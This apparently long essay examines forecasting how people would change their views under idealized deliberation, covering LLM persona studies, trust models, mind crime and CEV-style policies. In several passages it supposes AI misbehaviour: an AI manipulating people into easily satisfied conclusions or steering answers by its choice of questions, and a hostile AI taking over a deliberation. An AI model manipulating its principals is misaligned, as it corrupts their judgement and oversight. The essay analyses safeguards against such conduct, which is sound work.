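Over a few days of deliberation, assuming that people won't change can be more accurate than simulating them badly. That assumption would have beaten all five models, though DeepSeek only narrowly. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile when real people became less so, and three other models exaggerated the change at least fivefold. DeepSeek's personas barely changed, yet they came closest to the real average.

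Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas both became 0.75 points less hostile, over three times the change in real people after they discussed politics. So a persona's opinion can move in the right direction for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

This is only a weak test of what a good model of an individual could do. The personas were not based on interviews, and the table covers only five questions. Real participants also talked to one another, while the personas only read, although Wali and Tayyab report similar results when personas saw one another's answers. Several companies have since released much stronger models.

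Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used newer models and richer information. They built agents from the survey records of 498 people connected with a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

In other experiments, Jang and colleagues put six agents in a debate, three on each side of a policy question. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion when each agent could see only its own contributions. Anyone reading the transcript of the original debate might still think that the arguments had persuaded the agents, because they gave reasons and responded to one another.

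They also found that agents changed sides far less often if they began with a one-line statement of their position, and that this line had as strong an effect as a whole opening argument. So in a deliberation built out of short sessions, what the notes contain could cause problems, as well as what they miss. If every imitation of Judith starts by reading "I think eating fish is fine", that sentence might keep her from changing her mind.

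These failures don't show that Dai is right. The agents may have lacked some inner feature of the people that nobody could put into words, or the language models may be bad at simulating how people change their minds. A better test would interview people before a deliberative poll, build twins from the full interviews and from bullet points, give the twins the same materials, and compare how each twin's views changed with how its human's did. If both kinds of twin predicted the changes equally well, what people can put into words would be enough to predict the effects of a deliberation of that length. The test would lack a perfect benchmark, though. Researchers can repeat a survey to measure how consistently people answer it, but they couldn't measure how consistently people respond to a new argument, because people can't hear it for the first time twice.

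### A model with hardly any person in it

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, modeled opinion change in America in One Room without simulating anyone's thoughts. The thesis adapts the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly move their opinions towards those of the people they trust. In each round,

*x*ᵢ(new) = *T*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *T*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *T*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

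where *x*ⱼ is person *j*'s present opinion and *T*ᵢⱼ is how much person *i* trusts person *j*. Each person's trust, including trust in themselves, adds up to 1.

Suppose Judith and her brother rate how wrong it is to eat fish, and start at 2 and 8 out of 10. In each round, they both move to a weighted average of their two current ratings. Judith gives her own rating a weight of 0.7 and his 0.3, while he gives his own 0.8 and hers 0.2. After one round they are at 3.8 and 6.8, and after two at 4.7 and 6.2. Their ratings converge on 5.6. The forecaster can skip the rounds, because with these weights the final rating is always 40% Judith's starting rating and 60% her brother's.

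Sahrani tried several sources of trust in the model. People might trust those who know more, which the poll measured with seven questions about government, or those who already agree with them. People might also give their own opinion more weight when others trust them, which Sahrani calls ego. Versions with ego fitted the real changes better than versions with knowledge, so being well informed may not make someone persuasive. The model reproduced some patterns in how opinions changed, but Sahrani fitted and checked it on the same poll, so it may do worse on another group.

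A few numbers per person can therefore capture something about how a group's opinions change. But the model leaves out arguments, so Judith can never end up above 8, even if she finds an argument that neither of them had thought of, and a group that starts out unanimous never changes its mind. Trust also stays constant. Sahrani calls this probably unrealistic but had no data on how trust changes during a deliberation. If Judith trusted her brother more each time he turned out to be right about fish, trust would be part of her changing state, and the forecaster would need a rule for how it grows.

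### Could the model be someone?

The more a model contains, the more reason there is to ask whether running it could harm anyone. The forecaster could follow Judith's deliberation at three levels of detail. They could write down the steps of an argument, such as "fish feel pain, needless pain is bad, so this is bad", and nobody thinks that writing these steps on paper causes suffering. They could run an abstract model of how Judith reasons, with numbers for her trust in her brother or her taste for simple principles, which is simple enough for a pocket calculator. Or they could run a detailed emulation of her brain that reproduces her memory of her father's boat and the sick feeling she gets when she thinks of it. If a computation can be conscious at all, this one probably would be.

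The hard cases are models more detailed than a few numbers but less detailed than a brain, and Yudkowsky thinks some of them could be people. An AI built to make accurate predictions has a reason to model people in more and more detail, and the best model might be detailed enough to be conscious. He grants that a capable AI would probably find a more efficient method than simulating one exact human after another, such as working with probabilities for many possible Judiths at once. But he thinks even an efficient, partly abstract model might include whatever it takes to be a person. If it did, harming it would be wrong even if it weren't Judith and didn't feel what she feels.

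The numbers could also be very large, because a forecaster can model one person many times. Path dependence makes this worse. Suppose a forecaster wants to know what ten copies of Judith would conclude about fish after thinking for a thousand years, and samples a thousand different orders of the arguments for each copy. If the emulations are conscious, they would have ten million years of experience in total.

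One safeguard would be a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It could wrongly return "don't know" for a harmless program, but it must never label a person "definitely not a person". A test that always returns "don't know" meets this requirement but is useless. Yudkowsky expects a useful test to be very hard to find, because it would have to rule out personhood in programs complex enough to predict people well. The test also mustn't run a person to detect one.

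He also sees a problem with one obvious way to find out which programs count as people, which is to have an AI predict what humans would conclude after thinking about the question for a thousand years. That prediction is unusually likely to involve detailed models of people, so the AI might do the harm while learning what the harm is.

Christiano doubts that this circle exists. He asks Yudkowsky to imagine the first AI that can predict his answers to questions like "Might this program be mind crime?" The AI only has to clear most useful programs and flag every harmful one as a possible problem. Christiano finds it implausible that such a system would have to contain suffering people, and asks why questions about mind crime should be so much harder than similar questions that AI can answer without simulating anyone. He adds that if an AI is running a program to predict what a person will do,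 that purpose alone is a reason for caution.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI could record many of his remarks and still be confused about what he meant, or how to apply it to a computer program. An AI that understood humans deeply enough could easily spot mind crime, but he doesn't see how it could gain that understanding without first committing a lot of mind crime.

Digital twins give Christiano some support, because they answer many questions about particular people fairly well and nobody had to emulate a brain to build them. Whether language models have experiences of their own is a separate question, since it would arise no matter whom they imitated. But the twins do best on familiar survey questions, and there is only weak evidence that language models can reproduce how people change their minds. Yudkowsky could say that fixing the remaining errors requires a more detailed model.

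Whether he is right depends on what causes those errors. If twins fail because they have the wrong value of *w*, the forecaster can correct it without creating a new mind. If they fail because Judith's conclusion depends on how a memory of a gasping fish makes her feel, and on everything that feeling brings to mind, an accurate model may need something much closer to her inner life.

Yudkowsky also mentions ways to limit the harm, such as storing the modeled people instead of deleting them and keeping them mostly happy. The second could make the forecast of Judith less accurate. Distress may be part of what changes her mind, and a simulated Judith who never feels any might go on eating fish.

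## Should idealized deliberation keep a person's starting style or let it change?

A forecaster with a perfect and harmless simulation of Judith would still have to decide which deliberation to simulate. Suppose her year of reading about fish begins a thousand-year deliberation. In the first year she stops treating a fish's silence as a sign that its suffering doesn't matter, and she gives up eating fish. Over the next two centuries she examines hundreds of other moral feelings. Some reverse when she rewords the question, and she traces others to her upbringing or to evolution. By the third century she gives no weight to any moral feeling. Then she asks what supports her belief that needless pain is bad, finds only a strong feeling, and drops the belief. She now sees nothing wrong with eating fish or drowning kittens.

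This Judith is better informed and more consistent than the one who started. She thinks the earlier Judith was naive, and the earlier Judith would be appalled by her. Whether the skeptic's conclusion shows what Judith should value depends on how far we let her reasoning style change. The table shows how four policies might apply to this example.

| Policy | What happens to her style | Her conclusion about eating fish |
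|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting style | She goes on treating strong feelings as proof | It's fine, because fish hardly matter |
| Allow only changes she would now endorse | She discounts feelings that fail tests she already accepts | It's wrong |
| Let her style develop freely | She comes to distrust every moral feeling | It isn't wrong, because nothing is |
| Compare many possible deliberations | It varies from one deliberation to the next | It depends on how we combine them |

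Better forecasting can't show which policy is right, because each one calls for a forecast of something different.

### Why the facts don't choose a policy

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers three ways to justify choosing one idealized procedure over another, and finds problems with all of them. The justification could be independent of the person's attitudes, or it could depend on her current attitudes or on the ones she would have once idealized.

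If we set Judith's attitudes aside, the most promising procedure is to give her full information and see what she wants, since nobody could then say she had overlooked something. But two Judiths could know exactly where each of their moral feelings came from and still disagree about whether a feeling with that origin should count. Carlsmith argues that if the facts Judith has now can't settle what she should want for its own sake, more facts won't either.

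Carlsmith also doubts that a fully informed person would be similar enough to the original to have any authority over them. Such a person might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a version of the dog with a brain that large. If not, we need to explain why humans should consult such versions of themselves.

Another idea is to borrow the reasoning standards that work in fields where people can check the answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, Judith should prefer simple theories in ethics too. This would suit a forecaster, who could work out the right style from the track record of other fields without predicting how Judith's own style would develop. But simplicity is useful in physics because it helps people find truths that don't depend on what people think. On the view Carlsmith is examining, a result is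 correct because idealized deliberation reaches it, so there is no separate truth for simplicity to help Judith find. The idea still seems sound for the factual parts of her question, such as how much fish feel.

### Keeping the starting style

Holding Judith's style constant would stop her from becoming a skeptic. Some people may want this for themselves. A questioner in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that many people may be caught up in status games that make them want to keep further reflection from changing their moral views.

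The policy also preserves Judith's mistakes. If she has to spend a thousand years treating her feeling that fish hardly matter as proof, nothing she learns about the feeling can change her conclusion.

Keeping Judith's starting style fixed may not be faithful to the starting Judith. She already agrees that people should trust their intuitions less if their answers change with the wording of a question. If we stop her from doing so when her own answers change, we override part of the style we meant to keep. We could instead keep her whole updating rule, including how it changes her style, but that means letting her style develop freely.

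The forecaster has to predict what someone with Judith's starting style would conclude if that style never changed. The forecaster may still have to predict how her beliefs would change along the way, since the order in which she considers arguments can affect her conclusions even when her style is fixed. Over a year or two, the forecast would probably be about the same as if her style could change, because adults' thinking styles seem fairly stable. Over centuries, it would describe a person Judith might never have become, so nobody could check it against her.

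### Changes she would endorse now

A less rigid policy lets Judith decide which changes to accept. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes something like this. Yudkowsky wants people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so an AI has to find out which of her desires and traits Judith wants it to consider before it works out what she would want.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count killing Steve as something Fred would want on reflection.

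Judith's case is less clear because she wants to discard feelings that come from mere habit but also wants to remain someone who is horrified by cruelty. Yudkowsky calls this kind of conflict *muddle*. His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, suggests how an AI could handle such conflicts. The AI would start from the preferences people show in their behavior, then correct them using people's preferences about their own preferences. These higher-level preferences include not wanting to act on certain influences, such as a prejudice, and wanting to decide in a certain way, such as consistently over time.

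People can also have preferences at a still higher level. Many think a new option shouldn't change their choice between two others. Someone who has picked apple pie over blueberry shouldn't switch to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. But a guest who politely takes the second-largest piece of cake breaks this rule, because they would choose a different piece if the largest were removed. Most people would approve of the guest, so they want the rule to have exceptions.

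Judith might likewise want to discard every feeling with a suspicious origin, except her horror at cruelty. In Armstrong's model, higher-level preferences override lower ones, so the exception would stand. He stops after a few levels because an endless series of levels might never reach a stable result. His later agenda, as *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarizes it, also works from the highest level downwards, but revises the procedure itself after each level.

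Carlsmith has several objections to relying on a person's present attitudes like this. Judith's wishes about how to reflect may conflict as badly as her other wishes. Even if they don't, it isn't clear why they should take priority, since her wish to be consistent and her horror at cruelty are both just things she cares about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, acknowledges a similar problem. If idealization gives people more self-control, someone has to decide which parts of a person should control the others. Carlsmith also points out that if Judith's present attitudes fix the procedure, she can't be wrong about it. Yet people often decide that a method is bad because of where it leads.

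### Small steps and large ones

Judith could accept every step towards total distrust of her gut feelings and still reject the result. Suppose *w*, the weight she gives to argument over gut feeling, starts at 0.3, and she will always accept a change of up to 0.05. After fourteen increases of 0.05, *w* is 1, but she would have refused to go straight to 1 at the start.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, probably Christiano, recommends idealizing in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. The commenter adds that this becomes less useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems, because they then face hard questions about which idealizations are best. Judith's distrust of all moral feeling raises that sort of question.

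Yudkowsky's measure of *distance*, roughly how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as they are now, would detect this drift. The distance is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would agree only after long education and argument, and long if they would find the wish incomprehensible. He expects people to revise their idea of wisdom as they become wiser, and wants the AI to track the distance as they do.

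Yudkowsky thinks that the more distant a future self is from the present person, the less its wishes should count as reasons to act, though its warnings should keep more of their weight. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. By the same logic, nobody should start drowning kittens because a distant version of Judith sees nothing wrong with it. However, he is unsure whether these rules belong in the AI's initial instructions, since they could make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

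### Approving a change that ends reflection

A person's present approval of a change to their own reasoning can be dangerous. Dai imagines someone who wants to make themselves 100% certain that God exists before thinking about it further. Humans can't do this, so the person keeps thinking and eventually realizes that the plan was a bad idea. An idealized version of the person, able to edit their own mind, could carry out the plan immediately, before realizing the mistake.

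They would never discover the mistake, because no evidence can shift a belief that someone holds with complete certainty. Suppose a person is 99.9% certain that God exists and then meets ten independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if God doesn't exist as if God does. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to about 0.01%, but if they had started at 100%, it would stay at 100%.

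Human reflection may be safe partly because people can't make all the changes they want. More power over their own minds would remove this protection. Banning any change that a person couldn't later reverse seems sensible, but the believer in Dai's example would object to the ban, so we couldn't justify it by the believer's present attitudes.

To apply the policy of endorsed changes, a forecaster has to predict which changes Judith would accept, though they can ask her about some of them. Armstrong warns that an AI could manipulate her answers through its choice of questions, and suggests using evidence it can't influence, such as how people behaved over the past year. If today's Judith judges every change, her standard of approval stays fixed, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict how it would develop. But she can't judge the possible changes properly unless someone thinks of them and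 works out where they lead. If each later Judith judges the next step, the forecaster does have to predict how her standard would develop, because the judge keeps changing.

### Letting her style develop freely

The case for giving today's Judith no veto is that people are often horrified by real moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects a good future would horrify us in some way too. If Judith came to distrust her feelings for good reasons, her starting self may be horrified only because she still has much to learn.

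The skeptical Judith approves of the process that made her skeptical. But using her approval to justify that process relies on idealized attitudes, which Carlsmith points out is circular. The right idealization would be whichever one a person would choose if idealized, and we can't find out which one that is without already having an idealization.

Carlsmith argues that it isn't enough for a procedure to lead people to approve of that same procedure, because "self-ratification is too cheap." Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment. The requirement is about as weak as Lewis's demand that a method recommend itself, which a crystal ball can meet. It also gives us no way to choose between the possible Judiths, since one who kept her horror at cruelty would approve of her own route just as firmly.

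Extra checks don't remove the difficulty. If other copies of Judith have to approve each step, they could be mistaken too, so a further group should check them, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop adding checks.

He also considers how to tell insight from manipulation. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Altruists who haven't read it would call this brainwashing, while those it converted would say they now see clearly. One possible sign of manipulation is that the persuasion would have worked whatever its content.

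A forecaster could try this on Judith by simulating her with different books. If she became a skeptic after three centuries alone whatever she read, the arguments in the books probably weren't the reason. But the test isn't reliable in either direction. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, which seems harmless, and the novel may have its effect only because of what it says.

Under this policy, the forecaster has to predict Judith's style as well as her conclusion. Whether they also have to predict each step along the way depends on her updating rule. If her trust in argument always settled at the same level, as in one of the toy models, they could skip the steps. But if one book at the right moment could turn her into a skeptic, they might have to follow everything she reads.

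### From a hypothetical deliberation to a real one

Christiano's 2012 proposal relies on free development, although he didn't think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. It uses brain scans to define a model of a particular person and puts that person in a hypothetical world with unlimited computing power. After thinking for as long as they like, they produce a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize that number.

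*Formalizing value extrapolation* discusses several problems with this idea that matter for Judith. One is that the AI might in practice have to run the whole deliberation, which could use up the universe's resources.

The setting could also change the person's style. They would have to create their surroundings from scratch, and their first choices could influence all the later ones. Having infinitely powerful computers would also make them realize that their situation was hypothetical, which might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter. So conditions meant to let Judith think freely could push her thinking in a direction it would never take in ordinary life.

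Christiano later moved towards having people actually deliberate. An AI would keep them safe, preserve their options, let them reflect however they want, and then do what they decide. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* defines something as valuable to the extent that a person "would/did" judge it valuable after extensive deliberation, which covers both hypothetical and actual deliberation.

If the AI's only goal were to satisfy whatever people concluded, it would have a reason to manipulate them into conclusions that are easy to satisfy. To avoid this, Christiano proposes having people judge short stretches of their own development. Every hour, for example, Judith's values would be used to judge who she had become and to estimate what share of the value was lost by replacing her with that person. The AI's score would be the product of the shares kept in each hour and a final verdict on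 its actions. If it replaced Judith with an obedient robot, one of these numbers would be close to zero, and later success could not make up for it.

Because the shares are multiplied, slow changes accumulate. A loss of 0.01% an hour would leave about 42% after a year, so multiplying might catch a gradual slide into skepticism. But Judith could hardly tell a loss of 0.01% from no loss, so over a long deliberation the result could depend mostly on small errors in her estimates. Christiano himself expects many problems with this way of combining the numbers.

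The forecaster has much less work to do when the deliberation is real, because Judith produces the trajectory by living through it. The AI still has to predict which of its own actions would distort her thinking, a difficulty that came up in Christiano's exchange with Dai. Real deliberation also produces only one trajectory. If Judith becomes a skeptic because she happened to read one book before another, nobody can observe what she would have concluded had she read them in the opposite order.

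### Comparing many possible deliberations

Simulation would let a forecaster compare those two Judiths, and many others. Yudkowsky uses the term *spread* for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are random, unpredictable or too hard to compute. For example, there might be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Where people's wishes have a lot of spread, he wants the AI to leave their options open. If there is too much spread and muddle overall, he wants the AI to shut down safely or ask a programmer for help, and never guess.

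Arbital gives a similarly cautious example about pizza. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could try to predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depended heavily on how we explained this, we could fall back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own topping. This is a good way to handle path dependence in general, at least when the decision can wait.

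Suppose the forecaster simulates 100 deliberations. Judith ends up distrusting all moral feelings in 55 of them, condemning the eating of fish in 40, and caring only about herself in 5. If we count the skeptics as saying that eating fish is permissible, there is a 60 to 40 majority for permitting it. If we count them as having no moral view, there is a 40 to 5 majority against. So the forecaster could predict every deliberation correctly and still not know what Judith should do.

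This would matter less if nearly all her deliberations reached the same conclusion. Carlsmith takes that hope seriously, but he also imagines a bad idea that takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, so that they all agree but might all be wrong.

He also suggests that we could tolerate some disagreement. Even if his idealized selves differed on a lot, hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that he shouldn't either. Judith could use this kind of partial agreement too, but the skeptics wouldn't agree that cruelty is wrong, which is where she would most want agreement.

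### Letting the deliberations judge each other

Someone also has to decide which deliberations to include. Yudkowsky would leave much of this decision to people's extrapolated wishes. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is only a starting procedure that can rewrite or replace itself once it has determined what procedure people would want. The resulting procedure might not extrapolate wishes at all.

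He admits that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. An AI could survey these end points to see whether one clearly stands out. If none does, he would accept any that makes the future a good place to live. He remarks that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect humanity's future just as much. That is a fair point about luck, but it doesn't justify letting Judith's conclusion depend on a carelessly chosen definition.

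The programmers also can't keep trying definitions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) until they like the result. According to Arbital, if a project went through a dozen definitions, the one it finally accepted would probably be the first whose remaining flaws the programmers couldn't see.

Another suggestion is to let the versions of a person who emerge from each possible deliberation judge the other deliberations. For example, if a hostile AI took over in one deliberation, the versions from the others could reject its conclusions. We then look for a set of weights in which each deliberation's weight equals the approval it gets from the others, with each version's approval counted in proportion to the weight of its own deliberation. In a made-up example, the versions of Judith divide their approval among three groups. One group, the moderates, still trusts some moral feelings.

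| | Approval for moderates | Approval for skeptics | Approval for egoists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given by moderates | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Given by skeptics | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Given by egoists | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If we leave out the egoists, the weights settle at 43% for the moderates and 57% for the skeptics, whatever their starting values. But if the egoists start with a third of the influence, they keep it forever, even though nobody else approves of them. This is another case of Carlsmith's problem that self-ratification is too easy. If we forbade groups to approve of themselves, the egoists would end up with no influence, but two groups of egoists could get around this rule by approving of each other.

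The result also depends on whether the judges can recognize good reasoning. Dai observes that philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what follows from it. He thinks we may need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone eventually agrees. Without it, moderate or skeptical judges may mostly approve of people who share their outlook.

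The forecaster needs many trajectories for this policy, but perhaps only rough ones. A random sample of 100 deliberations is enough to estimate the share of skeptics to within about 10 percentage points. Yudkowsky suggests that many fine details of a person's mind might only add to the spread, so an AI could leave them out. He also hopes that forecasts for the whole of humanity would be more reliable than forecasts for one person, and could be made without creating conscious simulations. But he worries that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the forecast on some moral questions. The simulations are also harder to keep simple if the deliberations have to judge one another, because the simulated Judiths then need enough detail to understand each other's reasons.

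Carlsmith rejects the idea that any idealized self has the final say. He would treat such selves as advisers and decide for himself how far to trust them, probably trusting them less as they became stranger. If Judith did the same, she could ask the forecaster for the skeptic's best arguments as well as the skeptic's conclusion. She might ask what the skeptic thinks is wrong with the feeling that needless pain is bad, and find the answer unconvincing.
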